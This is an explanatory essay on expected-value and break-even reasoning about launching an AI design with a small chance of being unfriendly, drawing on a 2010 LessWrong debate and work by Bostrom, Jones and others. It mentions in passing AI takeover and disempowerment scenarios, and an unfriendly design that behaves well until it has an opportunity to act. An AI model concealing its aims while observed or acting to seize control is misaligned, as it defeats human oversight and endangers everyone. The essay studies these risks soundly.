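# Deciding Whether to Launch an AI Design That Has a Small Chance of Being Unfriendly

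## What the question asks and the ideas it uses

Deciding whether to launch an AI design that might be unfriendly is a choice under uncertainty with very unequal stakes. The developers think the design would probably do great good. They also think there is a small chance, perhaps 1% or 0.1%, that it would turn against human interests in a way nobody could reverse. One way to decide is to multiply the chance of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, add up the results for launching and for holding back, and compare the totals. People disagree about whether this method suits a risk of this kind, and those who accept it can still get opposite answers from it.

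An exchange of comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, shows how easily that happens. In November 2010, under a post titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish", one commenter suggested that a sufficiently low chance of disaster becomes negligible beside other risks. Another asked how low was low enough. This commenter wrote that even an AI with a 99.9% chance of success leaves a 0.1% chance of killing every human alive, and that 0.1% of 6.5 billion people is 6.5 million. The commenter held that launching was morally equivalent to killing that many people for certain, and so defended a comparison with the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews.

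In the next reply, the same arithmetic favours launching. Suppose that launching now carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and a 0.2% chance of saving everyone. Expected deaths are 6.5 million and expected rescues 13 million, so launching saves a net 6.5 million lives in expectation, and by this reasoning whoever refuses to launch is to blame. Someone else then pointed out that this fails if more work could improve the odds, an objection that applies to both calculations. If another year of work would halve the chance of disaster, launching today and never launching may both be poor choices.

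### Who was arguing

The SIAI of the title was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many of its researchers and supporters held that nobody should build a general AI, one with abilities as broad as a person's, without first having something close to a proof that it would be safe. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once held the title of director of research at the institute, was then working on OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. Three days before the LessWrong post, he attacked the institute's view in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress toward advanced AI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

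Goertzel agreed that AI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he said no one had shown this was likely. He thought that any system able to run on real computers probably couldn't be proved safe. He also quoted a reader of his blog who had told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". The LessWrong commenter was defending that remark.

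Goertzel disputed that catastrophe was probable. In the defence, the commenter granted that it might be very improbable but argued that the launch was still wrong because so many lives were at stake. Someone can therefore reject the Scary Idea completely and still have to decide what to do about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

### What "Friendly" and "unfriendly" meant

"Friendly", with a capital letter, was a technical term in these debates, coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied it to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI more loosely, as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The opposite was "unFriendly"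 or "hostile", and both texts illustrate it with the machines of *The Matrix* and the *Terminator* films. Yudkowsky did not draw the term's boundary precisely. He wrote that most cases in which an AI kills a human would count as unfriendly, but that there might be extenuating circumstances, as there may be for a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it.

LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the term, says that an unfriendly AI might destroy humanity without hostility, as a side effect of trying to do something else. Film villains, who hate their victims, are therefore a poor guide to what worried people. One stock example Yudkowsky mentions is an AI that is given a hard math problem and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to solve it. The entry also allows for systems that are neither Friendly nor Unfriendly,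 such as AIs too weak to matter on that scale and AIs whose effects depend on who operates them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the term "the alignment problem" in 2014, and according to LessWrong, "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" in current research from around 2015. Most people would now call an unfriendly AI "misaligned". In lower case, "unfriendly" can still simply describe an AI whose aims or conduct seriously conflict with human interests. A catastrophe is the irreversible failure that such an AI might cause, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. An unfriendly AI might not cause a catastrophe, because people might catch it in time and switch it off.

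### A design with a 1% chance of being unfriendly

Suppose a developer has finished an AI design, and the people who know it best put the chance that it is unfriendly at 1%. If it is friendly, it will bring large benefits, including cures for diseases, but if it is unfriendly, launching it will eventually end in catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all of the about 8 billion people alive, the LessWrong method of multiplying the deaths by their probability gives 80 million expected deaths.

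The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real system, and the reasoning doesn't depend on its accuracy. The split into two outcomes is also a simplification. Another LessWrong commenter objected to calculations that assume a 1% chance that humanity ends and a 99% chance that everything goes well, because the 99% must include other outcomes, some about as probable as the disaster. That is correct, and a serious analysis would list them. It still makes sense to start with two outcomes, because that leaves the fewest quantities to argue about.

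### Credence, expected value and the baseline

The developer's 1% is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An airline can estimate how often a type of engine fails by counting failures over millions of flights. A new AI design has no such record, and there is only one of it. A developer who gives it a 1% chance of being unfriendly is as confident of that as of drawing the only red ball at random from an urn of 100. Two well-informed people can hold different credences without either having miscounted, and LessWrong readers were already complaining in 2010 that such figures were made up.

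Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The phrase "shut up and multiply", which the commenters used against each other, comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Feeling Moral*. The essay gives an example with two options. One saves 400 lives for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives. Yudkowsky assumes that the five-hundredth life saved matters as much as the first, and concludes that the gamble is better. Most people choose the certain 400. But when they hear the same options described as losses, with 100 people certain to die or a 10% chance that 500 die, a majority prefer the gamble.

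An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it need not be one of those outcomes. In the LessWrong case, either nobody dies or 6.5 billion people do, but a 0.1% chance of 6.5 billion deaths has the same expected deaths as the certainty of 6.5 million. Calling the two morally equivalent also requires the premise that expected deaths are all that matters, which many people who accept the arithmetic reject.

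Any verdict on launching also needs a baseline, which is what would happen if the developer did not launch, including the risks and losses. Goertzel appealed to this baseline in his answer to the Holocaust remark. Many people die each day, and advanced AI could help cure what kills them, so he wrote that his own view was closer to telling the cautious that "you're killing my grandma". He was joking, but holding back does have victims if the AI would have saved them.

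The score given to stopping can change the decision. Another LessWrong commenter, arguing against Goertzel, scored successful AI at +1, the end of humanity at −1,000,000, and stopping to work on safety theory at 0. With a 1% chance of the worst outcome, going ahead scores about −10,000. For a reader who gives the reasoning behind that 1% only a 1% chance of being right, going ahead still scores about −99. Both scores are worse than the 0 for stopping. But if stopping scored −200, to account for people who would die while the theorists worked, going ahead would be better in the second case.

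The baseline includes background risk, which is the chance of catastrophe from all causes other than the design in question, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or somebody else's AI. The 0.2% chance of "saving everyone" in the LessWrong reply makes sense only if there is background risk, since nobody can save humanity unless something would otherwise kill it. Suppose that background risk over the coming decades is 3%. If the developer launches the 1% design and it does nothing about the other dangers, the total chance of catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or just under 4%. If a friendly version would reduce background risk to 1%, the total after launching is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or just under 2%, so launching is safer than accepting the 3% baseline. These figures are all hypothetical, but they show that a developer can add a new danger to the world and still lower the total risk.

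Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that people who regard every existential risk (a risk of extinction or permanent ruin) as equally unacceptable will choose badly between such risks. They may prefer a plan with a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, and an alleged 5% chance of facing no risk, to a plan that is certain to face a 20% risk. The first plan has an 85.5% chance of disaster (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times that of the second.

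By 2008 Yudkowsky distrusted arguments for going ahead, especially his own. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls the careful reasons he once gave for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, and realizing that the risk could have killed him however good those reasons were. He decided he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." This is a good warning for developers who want to launch and are good at finding reasons to do so. As a general rule, though, it suits someone who is safe while they wait. A developer who faces a background risk of 3% is in danger either way, and has to compare the risk of launching with the risk of waiting.

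### Three probabilities that people confuse

A figure like 1% can be a credence about a design, a rate of bad acts per task, or a chance of catastrophe per month. Growing use of the system affects each of these differently, and mistaking one for another can change an estimate tenfold.

The developer's credence is about the design, so the copies are either all friendly or all unfriendly. If the developer runs a thousand copies, there is a 99% chance that none is unfriendly and a 1% chance that all are. The developer should therefore not expect about ten unfriendly copies, and running more copies does not average out the danger.

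The rate of bad acts per task does not reveal the credence that a design is unfriendly. Suppose testers find that an AI assistant wrongly deletes a file in one task out of 10,000. Its users should expect to lose about 100 files over a million tasks. People can usually repair such damage, and even a friendly design will cause some of it by mistake. A system that commits no bad acts in a million tasks may still be unfriendly, if its aims depart from human interests only in situations that those tasks never included.

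The hazard rate brings in time. It is the chance of catastrophe per month or year, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is h per month and stays constant, the chance of getting through one month is 1 − h, the chance of getting through n months is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the chance of catastrophe at some point in those n months is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a probability of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year. Adding 1% twelve times gives 12%, which is slightly too high because the later months pose a danger only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over longer periods, addition overstates the probability by much more, but even a small monthly hazard leads to a large total probability.

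| Constant hazard per month | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 45.3% | 70.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If the monthly hazard stays constant, however small it is, the chance of catastrophe approaches certainty over time, but this need not happen if the hazard falls. The chance of survival is the product of the monthly chances of survival, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) and so on, where h₁ is the hazard in the first month. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every month, the chance of catastrophe over all future time stays just below 2%.

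The running example shows the error that comes from confusing a credence with a hazard. Suppose the design has a 1% chance of being unfriendly and, if it is unfriendly, a 10% chance each month of causing catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe in the first month is 1% of 10%, or 0.1%. An analyst who treated that as a constant monthly hazard would read 11.3% off the table for ten years of operation. The correct figure cannot exceed 1%, because the design has a 99% chance of being friendly, and a friendly design has no such hazard. The accumulated chance is about 0.7% after one year and then slowly approaches 1%.

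Each month without a failure is some evidence that the design is friendly. After twelve such months, the developer's credence that it is unfriendly should drop from 1% to about 0.3%. That figure holds only if an unfriendly design has a steady 10% chance of failing each month. If an unfriendly design would behave well until it had an opportunity to act, the developer would learn very little from a year without failures.

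## Calculating the break-even probability

The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which launching and not launching have equal expected value. Let p be the chance that the design fails, G the value of a launch that succeeds, L the value of catastrophe, and B the value of the baseline. Launching leads to G with probability 1 − p and to L with probability p, so its expected value is

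(1 − p)G + pL, which equals G − p(G − L).

Holding back is worth B, which is itself an expected value if the baseline is uncertain. Launching is better when G − p(G − L) is greater than B, or in other words when p(G − L) is less than G − B. Success is better than catastrophe, so G − L is positive and both sides can be divided by it. The rule is then to launch when

p < (G − B)/(G − L).

The numerator is the value success would add to the baseline, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. Expressed in odds, the rule is that launching is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) is less than (G − B)/(B − L). A 1% chance of failure is odds of 1 to 99, so launching is worthwhile only if success would add more than 1/99 of what catastrophe would take away from the baseline.

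Doctors use a version of this rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. Under the rule, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is the gain from treating a patient who has the disease and the harm is the loss from treating one who doesn't. If launching a friendly design would add 10 points to the baseline and launching an unfriendly one would subtract 90, the design must be more than 1/(1 + 10/90) = 90% likely to be friendly, so the chance that it is unfriendly must be below 10%.

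### The 1% design on a scale of points

Suppose catastrophe is worth 0 and the baseline is worth 90. If success is worth 100, the break-even probability of catastrophe is (100 − 90)/(100 − 0), or 10%, and the design with a 1% risk is well below that. If success is worth only 91, the break-even probability is 1/91, or about 1.1%, and the same design is barely worth launching.

| Value of success | Break-even probability | Expected value of launching the 1% design | Better choice (baseline = 90) |
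|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5 | 0.55% | 89.6 | Hold back |
| 91 | 1.1% | 90.09 | Launch, barely |
| 92 | 2.2% | 91.08 | Launch |
| 100 | 10% | 99 | Launch |
| 180 | 50% | 178.2 | Launch |

If success is worth 91, launching is better by only 0.09 points. It would be worse if the chance of failure were 1.2% instead of 1%, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new AI design precisely enough to distinguish the two. If success is worth 100, launching would still be better even if the chance of failure were 9%, nine times the estimate.

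Nobody can look up the value of the world in points, so the scale has to be constructed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to do this. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If you would be just as happy with a guaranteed trip to Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on your scale. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every score, or doubling them all, doesn't change the break-even probability, which depends only on the relative distances between scores. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) describes how health economists use the same method. People choose between living for some years in a given state of health and a gamble between full health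 and immediate death, and the interviewer varies the chance of death until they are indifferent.

On a utility scale where success is 100 and catastrophe is 0, rating the baseline at 90 means being indifferent between the baseline and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The break-even formula then returns the same 10%. It gives new information only when the values come from another source, such as a count of lives, years of life or chances of survival.

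### Why "small" depends on the gain

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the formula gives the same answer. For a passenger with 40 years left to live who cares only about time, the gain is five minutes out of about 21 million, so the break-even probability is roughly one in 4.2 million. The driver's 1% is about 42,000 times that. A 1% risk of death would be excellent, however, for an operation on someone who would otherwise die within months.

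Some people state their break-even probability directly. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. If catastrophe has a value of 0 and the baseline is 90, a break-even probability of 2% means that learning the answers would raise the value of the world to about 91.8. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for whatever chance of extinction by AI a person finds acceptable. But Aaronson's number applies to a specific benefit, and someone who would accept a 2% risk for that might not accept it for a smaller benefit, such as a better chatbot.

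### When only survival counts

Suppose that nothing matters except whether humanity survives. Score survival 1 and catastrophe 0, so that the value of each option is simply its chance of survival. If the background risk is q, the baseline is worth 1 − q. If a friendly AI would remove all of that risk, G is 1, and the break-even probability is

(1 − (1 − q))/(1 − 0) = q.

Launching therefore helps only when p is below the background risk. If the background risk is 3%, launching a design with a 1% chance of being unfriendly would cut the total chance of catastrophe to 1%.

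A friendly AI might remove only part of the danger. If it would leave a risk of r, G is 1 − r and the break-even probability is (q − r)/(1 − r). If a friendly AI would cut the background risk from 3% to 1%, the break-even is just over 2%, so a design with a 1% chance of being unfriendly is still worth launching. If it would cut the risk only to 2.5%, the break-even is about 0.5%, and launching the same design would make the world more dangerous. The design is worth launching only if a friendly version would bring the background risk down to about 2% or lower.

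The break-even probability also depends on the period over which the background risk is counted. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 3% over 30 years and 9.5% over a century, so an analyst who chooses the longer period roughly triples the break-even probability. The century figure is right only if not launching would mean a century without the AI's protection.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson made a comparison of this kind about the whole race to build generative AI. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was already well above 2% before AI. He put the probability that the race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity at a similar or perhaps higher level. He favoured proceeding with extreme caution. If only survival counts, however, equal chances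 of causing and preventing extinction cancel out. His figures therefore support proceeding only if the race is more likely to save humanity than to end it, or if AI's other benefits also count.

### The two multiplications of 2010

The commenter in the 2010 exchange who multiplied 0.1% by 6.5 billion people correctly calculated the expected deaths from launching, but compared them with a world in which none of those people was in danger. If the baseline is as good as success, G − B is zero, so the break-even probability is zero and even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is unacceptable. When someone else pointed out that the AI might reduce other existential risks by more than it added, the commenter replied that other effects don't change the fact that the developer is killing people. That reply assumes that deaths a developer causes weigh more than deaths a developer fails to prevent,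 a moral claim that may be true but doesn't follow from the multiplication.

The reply accounted for the background risk by adding a 0.2% chance of saving everyone. If the background risk is about 0.2% and a friendly AI would remove it, the break-even probability of failure is also about 0.2%, so a design with a 0.1% chance of failure passes. The arithmetic is right, but nobody gave a reason for the 0.2%. With a 0.05% chance of saving everyone, the same calculation would have counted against the launch.

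Häggström does a similar calculation for a single AI model. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, it would kill 8,000 people on average, which he considers a lot of deaths for one product. He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, partly because he distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and he declines to say how large a benefit would justify the risk. If only deaths among people now alive mattered, the benefit would not need to be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, so a model that prevented little more than an hour's worth of those deaths would offset the expected 8,000. People who think extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves will want a lower L, and would need a much larger benefit to justify the same risk.

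### Choosing the baseline

The break-even probability falls toward zero as B approaches G, because success would add almost nothing, and rises toward 100% as B approaches L, because failure would lose almost nothing. Two people who agree about p will therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same design if one assumes the world is safe without the AI and the other assumes it is doomed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that there is no safe baseline. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without surgery but might die immediately from the operation. He supposes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds. If immediate death counts as 0 years, the break-even probability of death from launching is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

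Taxi passengers should refuse a 1% risk, while a dying patient might accept a 50% one. Which of them humanity resembles depends on what one counts. If one counts years of life for existing people, humanity resembles the patient, because everyone now alive will die, most of them within decades. If one counts the survival of the species, humanity is closer to the taxi passengers. In that case, if the background risk is 3%, the break-even probability cannot be above 3%, however many years the AI might add to individual lives. Two analysts who agree on every forecast could therefore get break-even probabilities of 97% and 3% because they count different things.

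Whatever the unit, the baseline should be a forecast of the world without the launch, not the world as it is today. Medical research and work with older AI systems would continue without the new design. An analyst who credits the design with cures that researchers would have found within a few years anyway overstates the gain and accepts too much risk. Omitting background risk from the baseline makes the gain look too small, so the analyst accepts too little risk.

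### Failures of different severity

An unfriendly AI might not kill everyone, and some failures may be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual but permanent loss of human power. The total probability is the sum of the two, and an analyst can leave out the second only by explicitly assuming its probability is zero. Someone who estimates p by imagining only a sudden attack will therefore set it too low.

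The formula can cover several kinds of failure if L is their average value, with each weighted by its probability given that the design is unfriendly. Suppose an unfriendly design has a 50% chance of causing extinction (scored 0), a 30% chance of leaving people alive but permanently powerless (20), and a 20% chance of doing serious damage before people stop it (80). The average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 22. With the baseline at 90 and success at 91, the break-even probability rises slightly, from 1.1% to 1/(91 − 22), or about 1.4%.

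Even a small chance of an outcome worse than extinction can greatly lower the break-even probability. Suppose that 99% of failures end in extinction and 1% in a world of permanent, inescapable suffering, scored −10,000. The average score for failure is then −100. If success scores 91, the break-even probability drops to 1/191, or about 0.5%, so the design with a 1% chance of failure is no longer worth launching, although its chance of producing the world of suffering is only one in 10,000. How much weight to give this result depends on whether −10,000 is a reasonable score, and it is an extreme one. Anyone who accepts it would choose certain extinction over a gamble with a 99% chance of the baseline world and a 1% chance of the suffering.

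The benefit of a friendly design can also vary. If a friendly version is equally likely to produce an outcome worth 91 or to make no difference, leaving the value at 90, then G is the average, 90.5, and the break-even probability is again about 0.55%.

A developer can easily count the same good news twice when estimating p and L. Djulbegovic and colleagues found this mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome its treatment is meant to prevent, so that one event enters both the probability and the value. Suppose the developer thinks people would catch half of all unfriendly designs in time. The developer can keep p at 1% and raise L, the average value of failure, or can lower p to 0.5%, keep the value of catastrophe at 0, and include the caught designs in the average for G. Both lowering p and raising L would make the launch look safer than it is.

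### What the rule assumes

The formula describes one decision by one developer, with a fixed p and no chance to wait. A developer who launches more designs takes a new risk each time, and passing the test once doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

More testing could also change p. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) addresses the matching problem in medicine with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between, despite the test's risks.

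If a developer who holds back today can still launch next year, B is the value of the best plan that begins with holding back, which is at least the value of never launching. If success is worth 100, launching the design with a 1% risk now is worth 99, compared with 90 for never launching. But if a year's work would halve the risk and the delay did no harm, waiting would be worth 99.5.

Other developers also affect B. If a rival would launch a more dangerous design in the meantime, waiting is worth less, and the break-even probability for launching first goes up.

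## How the value placed on success and failure changes the answer

Several writers have used break-even rules of this kind to calculate the highest AI risk worth taking, and their limits range from about 0.001% to 97%. The limits differ because the writers disagree about what counts as a gain, how quickly further gains lose their value, and whose lives to include. Their views on how dangerous AI is don't affect the results, because each calculation solves for the acceptable risk.

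### Counting the years that living people have left

Bostrom gets his limit of 97% by considering a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it, and comparing 1,400 remaining years of life after a successful launch with 40 if it is never launched. The 40 years are life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the world's median age, a little over 30. For the 1,400 years, he assumes that after a success, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

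His general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so this is the break-even formula with death scored at 0 and each kind of life scored as its quality times its length. The results below include a case where ageing is hard to slow and success adds only 20 years, for a total of 60.

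| Quality of life after success | Limit if people then have 1,400 years | Limit if people then have 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

The 1% design passes easily. With no change in quality, it would have to add only about five months to the average remaining life.

The 97% limit assumes that a year of life is equally valuable whenever it comes, but many economists discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 of today's years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops to 44%. If success adds 20 years, discounting lowers the limit from 33% to 15%.

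The figure also assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the tenth. Bostrom doubts that most people would agree, since few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He borrows a measure of this reluctance from health economics and uses it in his later models, which are mostly about when to launch. In the simple choice of whether to launch, it lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. The setting he uses is mild, since a person with that level of reluctance would refuse the coin flip but still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their lifespan.

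A more serious problem is the assumption that, without superintelligence, people will go on dying at today's rate. Bostrom does find that a large drop in death rates from other medical research could justify a much longer wait before launching. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability. If there were a 10% chance that ordinary research would give living people the same 1,400 years, the baseline would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years and the limit would be 87%. A 50% chance would lower the limit to 49%, far below the headline figure. But the breakthrough would have to be about 99% certain to justify rejecting the 1% design on these grounds.

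An average also hides disagreement between people. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, the highest acceptable risk is 67% for someone with 10 years left and 25% for someone with 60. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, though a grandmother may prefer caution for her grandchild's sake.

He rejects the view that a life is more or less full at 70, so that centuries more would add little. Part of his evidence is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued staying alive, but their answers also imply that a year in excellent health was worth at most about 9% more to them than a year in their current health. Perfect health alone would therefore not justify the "twice as good" row of the table.

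### Counting what people can buy

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares the benefit of more consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, with a risk of death. To do this, he uses the value that Americans place on small reductions in the risk of dying. This value is about $10 million per death avoided for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

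For small risks, this is nearly all anyone needs. A 1% risk of losing everything is about as bad as permanently losing 6% of consumption. To be worth launching, the 1% design therefore has to make people permanently 6% to 7% richer than they would otherwise be. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth a one-time sum of $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's economic output per head.

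For larger gains, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Another $1,000 a year matters far more to someone living on $2,000 than to a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility means the value a person gets from what they consume. Jones measures it with a parameter, γ (gamma). If a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much as before when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

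In Jones's simple model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. To keep the mathematics short, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. One more year is worth having as long as

(1% risk) × (value of a year of life, in years of consumption) < 10% growth.

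Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because extra money becomes less useful to them while they would still lose everything by dying. How soon it reaches ten depends on γ. When γ is 1, the ratio is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (with today's consumption set at 1), so consumption has to grow 55-fold for the logarithm to reach 4. When γ is 2, the ratio is 1 less than 7 times consumption, so it reaches ten after consumption rises by only 57%.

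| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

These totals depend heavily on the assumed yearly hazard of 1%. They mark the point where one more year would do more harm than good, so the whole venture would still be better than having no AI at some higher risks.

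Another problem with the simple model is that consumption stops growing once the AI is off. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets consumption keep growing at 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. In one of his cases, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, society should never switch the AI on. The change matters less when AI growth is very fast, because people become so rich that another 2% a year adds little. Leaving out growth without AI can therefore reverse a close decision.

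### Why infinite wealth adds little and longer lives add a lot

Jones's richer model deals with this by including 2% growth in the baseline. Society chooses once between adopting the AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction, and doing without it, so the cut-offs are true break-even probabilities. The AI brings either growth of 10% a year or an immediate "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite. In half of the cases, it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

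| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and death has a utility of 0, a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's consumption and only 7 at infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would also move people toward that ceiling, so the world without AI has an average utility of 6.5 over the future, with later years discounted as Jones discounts them. The break-even probability for infinite consumption is therefore (7 − 6.5)/7, or 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year has an average utility of 6.83, which gives a break-even probability of 4.9%.

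If γ is 1 or lower, utility has no ceiling, and any chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values, which many economists also use.

The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives in the same way, because they add more years at a score of 6 or 7 instead of raising the score of each year slightly. Jones writes that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. When γ is 2, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, so nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from longer lives.

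This explains much of the difference between Jones's and Bostrom's results. Bostrom's superintelligence cuts the death rate by 97%, while an AI that only makes people richer does not change it. With a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's limit is 44%, fairly close to Jones's figures for an AI that halves deaths. A developer who wants to justify a risk of 10% or 20% therefore needs good evidence of medical benefits, and forecasts of economic growth are not enough. The 1% design is acceptable in every cell of the table, but at γ = 3, with 10% growth and no medical benefit, doubling the estimated risk would be enough to reject it.

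The answer also varies with income. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. Poorer people therefore have more reason to accept risk for the sake of growth, as long as they would share in it.

### What if people are already near the ceiling?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious. They study AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. Growth rises from 1.75% a year to perhaps 30% if the AI's aims match human welfare, and everyone dies immediately if they don't. Growiec and Prettner ask what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept, using the same kind of utility function as Jones (they write θ for γ). At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would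 accept at most about 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and 0.001% when it is 2. They regard 1.5 as realistic, so their planner would reject the 1% design even if success meant 30% growth forever.

Jones's limit for γ = 2 is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's. Differences in growth and discount rates can't explain this gap, which comes mostly from where each model places the zero of utility. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum subsistence level, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone that far above zero is already close to the maximum possible utility and has almost nothing to gain. When γ is 1.5, a year of life in their model is worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at the average American consumption Jones uses, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000. If their case of 30% growth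 used Jones's value for a year of life, the limit would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

Growiec and Prettner vary the growth rate, the discount rate and γ, and describe their conclusions as robust. But they don't vary this starting level, on which the result depends. A limit of 0.28% may still be right for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of the deaths it involves, but that is a moral reason for caution, which can't be derived from estimates of how people feel about extra consumption.

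Their work also shows that a planner willing to accept a high risk may still give up a great deal to reduce it. The planner with γ = 1, who would take a 45% risk rather than go without the AI, would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is plausible because growth of 30% a year would soon make the remaining eighth larger than today's whole economy. If anything close to this is right, a developer whose design passes the break-even test still has strong reasons to spend heavily on making it safer.

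### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom calls his approach "person-affecting" because it considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal approach would also count everyone who might be born later. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today". He finds it especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped found longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority.

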